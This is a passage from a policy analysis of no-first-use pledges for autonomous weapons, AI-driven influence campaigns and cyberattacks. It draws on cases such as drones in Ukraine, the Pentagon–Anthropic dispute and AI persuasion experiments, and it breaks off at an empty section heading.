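Autonomy can be a software setting. A drone that follows a target chosen by its operator already has a camera, a processor and software that recognises objects. To make it choose its own targets, an engineer might only have to remove the step in which it waits for approval. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* similarly notes that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their operating mode.

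Even the phrase "selected by a human operator" can be unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is uncertain whether a human operator selected the targets. A rival could reasonably call this a breach of the pledge, while the brigade's commander could sincerely deny it.

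Jamming then gives armies a strong reason to change the setting. A pilot who flies a drone by radio loses control when the enemy drowns out the signal, but a drone that can finish the attack alone remains useful. An enemy could therefore use jamming to make the pledge much harder to keep, without breaking it. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits their range and can snag or break.

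Many armed forces also rely on automatic defences. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can fire at incoming missiles without human approval, which could come too late to stop them. A workable pledge would have to exempt such weapons, but exempting all "defensive" weapons would be too broad, because air defences can also shoot down aircraft with people on board. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and destroyed it, killing both crew members. An exemption for weapons that fire only at missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft would be clearer, though it would not prevent such mistakes.

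Finally, a breach may leave little evidence. The attacker can say that an operator approved the strike, and the attacker holds the records that would show whether this is true. In the repeated game described earlier, restraint required a discount factor of at least 0.8 if each round of cheating had a one-in-four chance of detection. If the chance is one in twenty, the threshold rises to about 0.95.

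An undetected breach would be less serious than it would be for superintelligence, because a few secret drone strikes would seldom decide a war between major powers. A state could overlook some doubtful cases and, if it kept its own autonomous weapons, still respond to a breach it discovered late. False accusations may be the greater danger, since a state that wanted to abandon its pledge could claim that almost any drone strike was the enemy's first use.

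### Has first use already happened in Ukraine?

The war in Ukraine shows how gradually autonomy can enter combat. Both sides have used drones with terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target on a screen and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight. Under Directive 3000.09 such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. A pledge that covered terminal guidance would therefore require an army to give up most of its hits, and neither side in this war would likely accept it.

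Some drones seem to have gone further. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone could recognise 64 types of military object and had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets on its own. Both claims come from interested parties, since Saker was promoting a product and Ukraine was describing an enemy weapon. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

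A promise never to be the first in history to use autonomous weapons would mean little, because first use has probably already happened, at least if it means a machine choosing a vehicle to attack. It is harder to tell whether a machine has chosen a person, because the public evidence is mostly claims by manufacturers, opponents and campaigners.

The history of poison gas suggests that a no-first-use pledge could be made even after a weapon has been used. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but states that later joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 with reservations counted first use afresh for each war and each opponent. A pledge on autonomous weapons could work the same way, so any use in Ukraine would not release the United States and China from promises to each other. But soldiers in 1925 could recognise a gas attack, and most armies had found gas less useful than they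 had hoped. Ukraine's experience suggests that autonomy is useful, since each step towards it has made drones more effective against jamming.

### Restraint by a supplier

Governments buy much of their AI from private companies, which can set limits on its use. In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether such limits could last. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Hiebert, it wanted to keep the limit on weapons until its models could ensure that the weapons would not mistakenly fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. This restraint depended on the models' reliability, not on what China or Russia did.

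The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. On 27 February it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the company from doing business with military contractors. It gave itself six months to remove Claude from its systems. The same day, it reached an agreement with OpenAI, and Elon Musk's xAI began supplying its Grok model for military use. The head of OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest a few days later.

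OpenAI's agreement allowed its models to run only in the cloud, and the company's head of national security argued that this would prevent anyone from building them directly into weapons or sensors. The rule is clear, and it may keep the models out of a drone that has to work without a connection. However, a model in a distant data centre can still recommend targets or, if the connection holds, direct a weapon.

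One serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a company's management, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw its product during a war. The counterargument is that a manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product is unreliable, and that refusing to sell it for a dangerous purpose does not stop the government from making its own. The dispute also seems to have been more about what the military might do later than what it does now. Tan reads Directive 3000.09 as showing that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though the department has never said directly that it doesn't deploy them.

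Suppliers faced a situation similar to a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that held back lost its customer and its competitors could take the business. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company willing to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". The government then strengthened that incentive in its June memorandum by telling national security agencies to end contracts with companies that showed a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, as summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials could grant waivers of up to one year.

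Hiebert reports that legal experts expected the government's case against Anthropic to fail in court, but even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to buy its models. A supplier's restraint could last longer if all capable suppliers adopted the same limit or Congress wrote it into law. The episode also weakens the previous section's idea that limits built into American AI systems could reassure rivals, because a government that can replace a supplier within a day can probably also replace a model that refuses its orders.

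### Machine-made target lists in the Iran campaign

Hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, American forces used Claude in operations against Iran, according to press reports cited by Hiebert. Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform that helps commanders assess intelligence and plan attacks. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

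None of this necessarily involved an autonomous weapon. If software proposes a building, an officer approves it and a missile flies to the coordinates, a person has selected the target under Directive 3000.09. The directive also does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapons, such as a program that only compiles a list. The United States could therefore have fought this part of the campaign in the same way while keeping a pledge never to use autonomous weapons first.

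Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have changed much either. One officer approving 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each. Many officers shared the work, so this is not an estimate of how long anyone took, but it shows why the number of approvals matters as well as whether a human gives them. People also tend to trust a computer's recommendation when they are short of time. An officer who sees only the targets software proposes may never learn which facts it missed.

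One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Officials cited by Newsweek blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude played any role in the strike.

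So far, nobody has shown publicly that AI caused the error. If it did, a rule requiring a human decision failed to prevent it. The agreement on human involvement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly reached in November 2026 would have the same weakness unless it covered how targets reach the person who approves them. Tan expects the problem to grow as weapons become parts of larger networks, because the autonomy may then lie outside the weapon.

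### Narrower promises

States could avoid some of these problems by promising less. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It also wanted limits on where armies use the rest, for how long, and against what kinds of targets. A state could pledge to observe such limits until its opponent broke them.

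A minimum decision time would address the Iranian case most directly. A state might promise that an officer will spend at least five minutes examining each target before an attack. The military objection is that a few minutes can be too long. A mobile missile launcher may drive away, troops under fire cannot wait, and an enemy that ignored the rule would act faster.

But speed matters less for planned attacks on buildings and other fixed targets. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which 11 officers could cover in one eight-hour shift. For such attacks, keeping the promise would require extra staff more than extra time. The promise could exempt urgent attacks and the interception of missiles, though commanders might then call too many attacks urgent. Its main weakness is that a rival could not check whether the army was keeping it. An officer could also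 wait out the five minutes and approve the target without looking at it.

Geographic limits would be easier to observe. A state could promise to use autonomous weapons only at sea, or never in cities. American weapons must already keep their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if they can't, they must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A promise to a rival would make some of those boundaries public.

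Commanders would object that an enemy could shelter in any area the pledge protected, and that a front line can move into a city within days. Jamming can also cause errors in a drone's estimate of its location. The army could still attack the protected area with weapons that people control. A drone could navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, and shut down if it couldn't confirm its position. A strike in the wrong place would be visible, but the victim would still have to show that the drone had chosen its own target. Banning all armed drones from the area would remove the need for that proof, but the army would give up much more military capability.

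A promise not to let machines select people as targets would still allow drones that hunt tanks and weapons that hunt radars, such as the Harpy. Software can recognise a tank by its shape, and a tank is nearly always a military target. A person may be a civilian, or a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and telling them apart from a legitimate target can depend on behaviour that a camera does not capture.

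However, soldiers on foot are among the most common targets in modern war, and Russian troops in Ukraine have often attacked on foot or by motorcycle. An army that kept the pledge might have to attack them with human-piloted drones, which the enemy can jam. The US government has also argued that automatic identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. That argument is stronger for vehicles and buildings than for people, because hitting a person accurately does not show that the person was a lawful target. The army would lose less by keeping the pledge where fibre-optic drones, artillery or human-controlled guns could do the same job. Tanks and motorcycles carry people too, so the two sides would have to list the vehicles that machines could attack.

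Landmines are the closest precedent, since a mine also attacks without a person choosing the victim. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans mines designed to be triggered by people but allows those designed for vehicles. More than 160 states joined, which suggests that armies can work with this distinction. The United States, Russia and China did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which the treaty had never bound. A no-first-use pledge limited to autonomous attacks on people would allow a state to make such attacks only after its opponent had done so. That might make it easier to keep than a permanent ban, but a country that expected an invasion would still want the weapons ready.

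## Could a pledge hold for information warfare?

Information warfare means trying to weaken or steer another country by changing what its people and leaders believe. A no-first-use pledge is much harder to apply to covert influence campaigns because the target, unlike an army attacked by autonomous weapons, may not know that it is under attack.

Information warfare covers several practices. In open persuasion, a state argues its case under its own name, for example through a foreign-language broadcaster. In covert impersonation, it poses as invented citizens, journalists or news sites. Deepfakes are realistic fake audio or video, often of real people saying things they never said. Election interference can use any of these methods or target the voting itself, for instance by altering the count.

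Few governments would give up open persuasion, so a workable pledge would have to be limited to deception. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines influence operations as efforts to manipulate public discourse in order to deceive people or influence them covertly, typically while hiding who is responsible. A pledge could use that definition without mentioning AI, whose role is hard to prove. But a state would then have to give up all its covert campaigns, including those written by people.

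### What AI changes

AI makes it cheaper to run covert campaigns on a large scale and in many languages. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a single account run by a French advertising agency. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, including some that retold the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a system that targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies with the help of census and electoral data.

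AI can also hold a conversation with each person it is trying to persuade. Previously, a campaign needed a human for every conversation.

### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 19 AI models talked to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. On average, a conversation moved people's opinions about 9 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the model argued for. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them about 16 points. In a follow-up on one model a month later, 36–42% of the effect remained.

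Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human experts in experiments with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, which suggests the advantage came from the speed and volume of the AI's replies.

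AI can also persuade people to act. In experiments with 14,779 British adults, talking to an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, so a foreign state might find it easier to stir up existing supporters than to convert opponents.

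Real voters seem harder to move. Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* in December 2025 that AI models arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump shifted Americans' preferences by only a couple of points, although the shifts were larger in Canada and Poland. David Rand, a co-author, told *Scientific American* that even the American effect was much larger than he would expect from campaign ads. About a third of the shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost. However, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and a covert campaign cannot count on people agreeing to discuss politics.

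In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens without that agreement. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

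The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their opinions only slightly. Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

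This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion by chatbot, though it tested only one restrained instruction on one issue. A company or government that controlled a popular chatbot could instruct it to persuade more forcefully, but that would increase the risk of exposure. Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

### What state campaigns have achieved

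Documented campaigns have also struggled to find an audience. Investigators often rate them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. The table gives the ratings that Anthropic and OpenAI assigned to operations they found on their own systems in 2025 and 2026.

| Operation | Who ran it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | An operator linked to Russian foreign intelligence | 4 |
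| "Cognitive warfare" in several languages | People working in or for three Iranian state institutions | 3 |
| About 70 fake news sites | A French advertising agency | 2 |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | An Istanbul technology company | 2 |
| Posts against American data centres and tariffs | Two groups, probably in China | 1 |

The Russian operation spread furthest because it already had a radio station. Anthropic found more generally that content reached the most people when state media distributed it. An operation that uses AI to write its articles still needs a way to reach readers. The ratings measure how far content spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. They also cover only the campaigns that the two companies caught, and one they missed might have done better.

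Russia and China had both used AI for information warfare by May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that two established networks, Russia's Doppelganger and China's Spamouflage, had used OpenAI's tools. China's effort has since grown. In February 2026 OpenAI described a well-resourced covert influence strategy it had discovered through the account of a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

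Russia then targeted the American midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes AI-manipulated videos of celebrities, fabricated claims about Democratic candidates and posts that imitated real news outlets. Nobody has publicly shown that this material changed any votes.

The United States has run covert campaigns too. In 2022 researchers exposed a network of fake accounts that US Central Command had used to spread bogus news articles. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the Defense Department had secretly tried to discredit China's Covid vaccine in Asia. Neither campaign, as reported, depended on AI, but the military wants to use AI for this work. The Intercept (2023) found contracting documents in which US Special Operations Command planned deception campaigns with deepfakes.

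In a later document, described in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), the same command asked for AI agents that could "suppress dissenting arguments" and influence foreign audiences in real time. A spokesman replied that people would oversee all such systems and that these operations do not target Americans. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that AI "tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective".

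### Could any state still claim not to have gone first?

Russia and China could not credibly claim that they have never used AI for covert influence. The United States might be able to, since the public record shows that its military wanted such tools but not that it has used them. The claim would impress few people, because the United States has run covert campaigns by other means. Both the Soviet Union and the United States also forged documents during the Cold War, long before AI could be used for covert influence.

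States could agree to ignore past use, as parties to the Geneva Protocol did in each new war. But influence campaigns continue in peacetime, without a clear beginning like the start of a war. Each side would probably already have fake accounts in place when a pledge took effect. The two governments would have to agree on a deadline for shutting them down, and neither could be sure the other had met it.

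### Will AI researchers become targets?

Some writers on online forums about AI safety argue that influence campaigns will target their own community, the people who work to prevent disasters from advanced AI. In *Information warfare historically revolved around human conduits*, trevor (2023) warned that information warfare could damage or even "decimate the AI safety community". Across various posts, these writers argue that militaries seek influence over the public mainly as a way to reach scientists and other elites. They claim that AI and social media data are making manipulation far more powerful, perhaps tenfold every four years, and that the people who shape AI's development become worth manipulating as AI becomes central to the rivalry between the United States and China.

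Strong evidence supports the claim that militaries want AI for influence. *The Influence Machine* (Telley, 2018), written by an American army major, described automated information operations as a way to defeat an enemy. The Special Operations documents show that this interest later became official.

There is also some evidence that states target elites. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted a supposed "expert community" based in Israel. Anthropic found people using Claude to write testimony for a UN Human Rights Council session and to compile files against UN investigators. The 2025 Special Operations document includes a request for a system that could study people who try to discredit American messages and write messages to influence each of them. But most of the campaigns in the table addressed ordinary voters,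 readers or listeners, so states do not target only elites.

Supporters of the argument also cite the Vietnam War, when protests drove some physicists to stop advising the Pentagon. This example shows that a military can lose scientists when public opinion changes, but not that Soviet propaganda caused the protests, which had ample domestic causes.

The evidence contradicts the claim that AI's persuasive power is growing rapidly, at least for conversations with chatbots. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the computing power behind a model made it only about 1.6 points more persuasive, and that personal information helped little. They did not test years of social media data, which forum writers consider the most dangerous kind, so the claim about such data remains speculative.

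The closest evidence that people in AI are targets comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group of accounts, probably in China, posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. Another was connected to fake accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. These campaigns targeted the AI industry's reputation, not the opinions of individual researchers, and few people paid attention to them. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject, though it published examples of the posts. There is no public evidence that a state has used AI to manipulate AI safety researchers. A successful attempt might stay secret, so researchers have reason to be careful with strangers who approach them, but not to assume that such a campaign exists.

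### Why retaliation in kind is a weak threat

Attribution is often slow. The American campaign against China's vaccine began in 2020, but the public learned of it only in 2024. Hired firms make it even harder to identify the government behind a campaign, if there is one. Anthropic traced the 70 fake news sites to the agency that ran them but could not confirm who its customers were.

Attribution can be quick. In October 2024, American agencies blamed Russia for a staged video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania about a day after it spread online. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the congressional intelligence committees, publicly blamed Russia for the midterm campaign before the 2026 vote. But both are Democrats and the campaign attacked their party, so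 some voters may have discounted the warning. A government that retaliates has to persuade its own public as well as its rival.

Retaliation would also hurt some states more than others. China blocks many foreign platforms and removes posts it dislikes, so an American campaign there would reach fewer people than a Chinese campaign in the United States. Brookings (2023) argues that democracies would harm themselves by replying with deepfakes, because they depend on an informed public. Authoritarian governments may be easier to mislead because they hear little honest criticism at home, but this makes their officials better targets than their public.

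Unequal exposure to information attacks weakens the threat of retaliation in the repeated game described earlier, where restraint held if the discount factor was at least 0.5. Suppose censorship protects one state so well that a mutual information war is worth 2.5 per round to it instead of 1. Its threshold rises to 0.8, even if its rival detects every breach at once. If the war is worth at least 3 to it, the value of mutual restraint, it won't hold back however patient it is.

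Governments disagree about what counts as an attack. In 2009 China, Russia and several Central Asian states signed an agreement that listed the spread of information harmful to a country's political system or its "spiritual" life as a threat to security. By that standard, an accurate American broadcast about corruption in Beijing could count as an attack. The United States would reject any pledge that covered such broadcasts, while China might see little value in a pledge that left them out.

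A 1936 treaty on radio broadcasting faced the same difficulty. Its parties promised to stop broadcasts that incited war or that they knew to be false and harmful to international understanding. The Soviet Union signed but reserved any right it had to reply in kind, which made its promise resemble a no-first-use pledge. Nazi Germany never joined, and the treaty did little to restrain propaganda during the Second World War.

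### What international law forbids

International law already prohibits one state from intervening in another's internal affairs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice explained that an intervention breaks this rule only if it uses coercion over a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its choice of political system.

Election results clearly meet the first condition. Coercion is harder to establish, because voters who are persuaded still make their own choice, even if the arguments are false. Some lawyers argue that large-scale deception can deprive people of a real choice, but states have not generally accepted this. States agree more readily about interference with the voting itself. In 2016 the US State Department's legal adviser said that manipulating another country's election results through computer networks would clearly violate the rule.

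A victim must also show that a state is responsible for the act. A government is normally responsible for a private company's campaign only if the company acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. This gives governments a reason to hire firms and keep their orders vague. The law therefore works best against the rarest form of interference, and limits on most covert persuasion depend on what states promise.

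### Narrower promises

One useful promise would be not to fake statements by a rival's leaders during a crisis. In March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion, a deepfake showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was clumsy, and he quickly denied it. A more convincing fake of a leader announcing, say, a nuclear launch could do great harm in the minutes before anyone exposed it.

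The act is easy to define, and the leader would know at once that the statement was false. Governments would also give up little, since both sides need to believe each other's messages in a crisis. Commanders might object that the laws of war allow tricks. Brookings itself gives the hypothetical example of a fake Russian general ordering troops away from a besieged city so that aid could enter. A pledge could allow armies to deceive troops on the battlefield and still protect statements by heads of government and messages about nuclear forces.

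This promise should not depend on the rival's behaviour. Replying to one fake nuclear order with another would only make the crisis more dangerous. The promise would not stop private individuals from making fakes, so governments would also need a hotline and a way to confirm that an order or message is genuine. These would also help when people suspect that a genuine message is fake. In Gabon, an attempted coup followed doubts about a video of the president, though the video may well have been genuine.

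States could also promise not to interfere with the counting of votes. Such interference has a clear definition, the law already supports such a promise, and officials can check the result against paper ballots. A victim could not retaliate in kind against a country without competitive elections, so it would have to respond with sanctions or other penalties. The promise would mainly restrain attacks on computer networks. A rival could still falsely claim that the count was rigged, which might damage trust almost as much.

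The third proposal is for a democracy to restrain itself before it uses a deepfake. The 2023 Brookings report suggested a "Deepfakes Equities Process", based on how the US government decides whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it for its own use. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea. Departments whose work a deepfake might affect would weigh its benefits against the damage to public trust before anyone released it. Diplomats, for instance, could object that a fake would make their own government's genuine recordings less believable.

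For propaganda, Brookings advises democracies not to answer deepfakes with deepfakes, which is more restraint than a no-first-use pledge requires. For other purposes, the review could approve a deepfake even against a rival that had never used one. A rival would also have no way to see the review's decisions. The government could at least publish the review's rules and which departments take part, as the United States did in 2017 for its review of software flaws.

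## Could a pledge cover cyberattacks run by AI?

A cyberattack that blacks out a city is easier to recognise than a covert influence campaign, so a no-first-use pledge might suit it better. The idea predates today's AI. In 1998, Route Fifty's *Should U.S. pledge not to make first cyberstrike?* warned that the United States had a great deal to lose from cyberwar because its financial system, utilities and pensions depended on computers.

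### A pledge against the worst attacks

The most developed proposal comes from the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2020), in *A Strategic Cyber No-First-Use Policy?*. Under it, the United States would promise not to be the first to launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies, or cyberattacks that directly impede a country's ability to launch its nuclear forces or call them back. A talk on PolicyEd, an educational site run by Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers the similar question of whether the United States should declare that it will not target critical infrastructure.

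The pledge would still allow spying, attacks on hackers' servers and attacks on an enemy's conventional military networks. It would also allow attacks on intelligence and missile-warning systems. Schneider accepts that these attacks may endanger nuclear stability, but conventional forces often use the same systems, so it is hard to tell which forces an attacker is targeting. The pledge would apply whether or not the attacker used AI.

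Schneider asks whether the reasons the United States has never made a nuclear pledge also apply in cyberspace. Some look weaker there. After a cyber pledge, the United States could still threaten to use nuclear weapons in response to the chemical, biological and cyber attacks that worried CNAS. Allies would also have less reason to object, since they rely on American nuclear protection and not on a threat to black out an enemy's cities.

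Other objections are at least as strong. Compliance would be hard to verify, since satellites cannot see malicious code the way they can count missile silos. The pledge would also rule out attacks that might save soldiers' lives, such as shutting off the power to an enemy port. The 1998 column accepted cyberattacks on military targets for this reason, but acknowledged that many targets, such as Baghdad's telephone exchange, serve both soldiers and civilians. A pledge could even make a war more destructive if a commander who had promised not to hack a power station bombed it instead.

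### How the United States moved away from restraint

Schneider's pledge would apply only to rare and severe attacks. Against everyday intrusions, the United States has become less restrained. In testimony to a congressional commission, Schneider (2022) described an earlier strategy that relied heavily on good defences and vague threats of punishment to deter attacks. A 2012 directive by President Barack Obama also required the president to approve any cyber operation likely to have significant consequences. This restraint had exceptions. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010.

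In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", a strategy of confronting hostile hackers continuously instead of waiting for a serious attack. The Defense Department's version, "defend forward", aims to halt malicious activity against American targets at its source (Atlantic Council, 2022). During the midterm elections that November, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. Some missions take place at the host government's request. In 2019 a team went to Montenegro to look for hackers in official networks, according to *How to Compete in Cyberspace* (Nakasone and Sulmeyer, 2020), which Paul Nakasone co-wrote while leading Cyber Command.

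Advocates of persistent engagement say that rivals did not reciprocate American restraint, and they have strong examples. In July 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure. That December, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

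IDA, a research institute that advises the US Defense Department, argues that deterrence works in crises and armed conflict but not against the more common activity below that level, where the United States has to keep the initiative. CSIS's *Toward a More Coercive Cyber Strategy* judges strategy by whether opponents' hostile actions have decreased, and concludes that American strategy was failing by that measure. Persistent engagement has not clearly reduced such actions either. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025) found that malicious activity against critical infrastructure was still increasing, though there might have been even more under the old strategy.

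A Cato Institute paper argues for restraint using data on cyber operations from 2000 to 2016. Few of the operations were meant to have a dramatic, decisive effect, and attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. If that is right, states have little to gain from an aggressive strategy, and it could upset a rivalry they have mostly kept within limits.

However, evidence from ordinary competition may not apply in a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, suggest that cyber operations can release pressure in calmer times but tempt states to act early when war seems likely, because they work best as a surprise. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, written during the Biden administration, notes that no one had yet experienced such operations in a military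 crisis between nuclear-armed peers.

The United States could keep persistent engagement and still make Schneider's pledge, since the two apply to different kinds of attack. But it would have to convince rivals that American hackers entering their networks to stop an intrusion were not also preparing to shut down a power grid.

### A wargame with 580 players

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame run with 580 players in 115 teams to make up for the lack of real cases. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in the disputed region and claimed it. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario but did not play against an opponent.

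The organisers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant the neighbour had such a weapon against the team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
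|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

No team's plan linked nuclear use to fear about a vulnerability, although many scholars had expected a state unsure of its own command network to use its nuclear weapons early for fear of losing them. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons.

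Confidence in the exploit was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces relied on a cyberattack, often combined with air strikes or other attacks. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. However, some teams responded to vulnerabilities by letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch.

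The most worrying result for a no-first-use pledge came from teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the first scenario, they used the exploit about half as often as teams with no vulnerability, so fear of a similar attack seems to have restrained some of them. In the second scenario, 92% used it. Mutual vulnerability therefore stopped restraining teams when the crisis became severe, which is when a pledge would matter most. Schneider and colleagues warn that a norm against attacking nuclear command networks may be hard to establish, and that states would have no real way to verify that rivals were observing it.

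The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Lindsay (2020) stresses how hard it would be to remotely access and covertly control a real nuclear command network. The players also faced no consequences, and most were not experts in cyber or nuclear policy. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 29 teams, so the gap between 21% and 11% is only about three teams. The game is much better evidence that leaders would be tempted to use such a weapon than of how often using it would lead to nuclear war.

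### When spying looks like an attack

Schneider's pledge would let a state keep spying on its rival's networks. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a nuclear-armed state could mistake cyber espionage for an attack on its nuclear forces. Spies and attackers both have to enter a network, learn how it works and stay hidden. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that most cyberattacks need this kind of preparation, so a state that found intruders during a crisis might expect an attack and use force first. That force might be nuclear. A brief from Deep Cuts, an arms-control project, notes that Russian doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack on critical sites that would undermine Russia's ability to respond with nuclear weapons.

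The great powers have given each other reasons for suspicion. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American utilities to prepare for disruptive attacks in a future conflict. China denied this. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed code inside Russia's power grid. A no-first-use pledge would not have forbidden either intrusion.

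States could go further and promise to stay out of each other's nuclear command networks. Any intrusion would then be a breach, whatever its purpose. Each side would lose some intelligence, including information that might reassure it in a crisis, and would still have to detect intruders.

Deciding whether a pledge should cover warning systems is harder. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) finds that attacks that exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making are especially dangerous. Feeding false data into a warning system could do this, yet the 2020 proposal leaves such systems out. Adding them would close the gap, but armed forces would be reluctant to rule out attacks on systems that also guide an enemy's conventional weapons.

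### What AI changes

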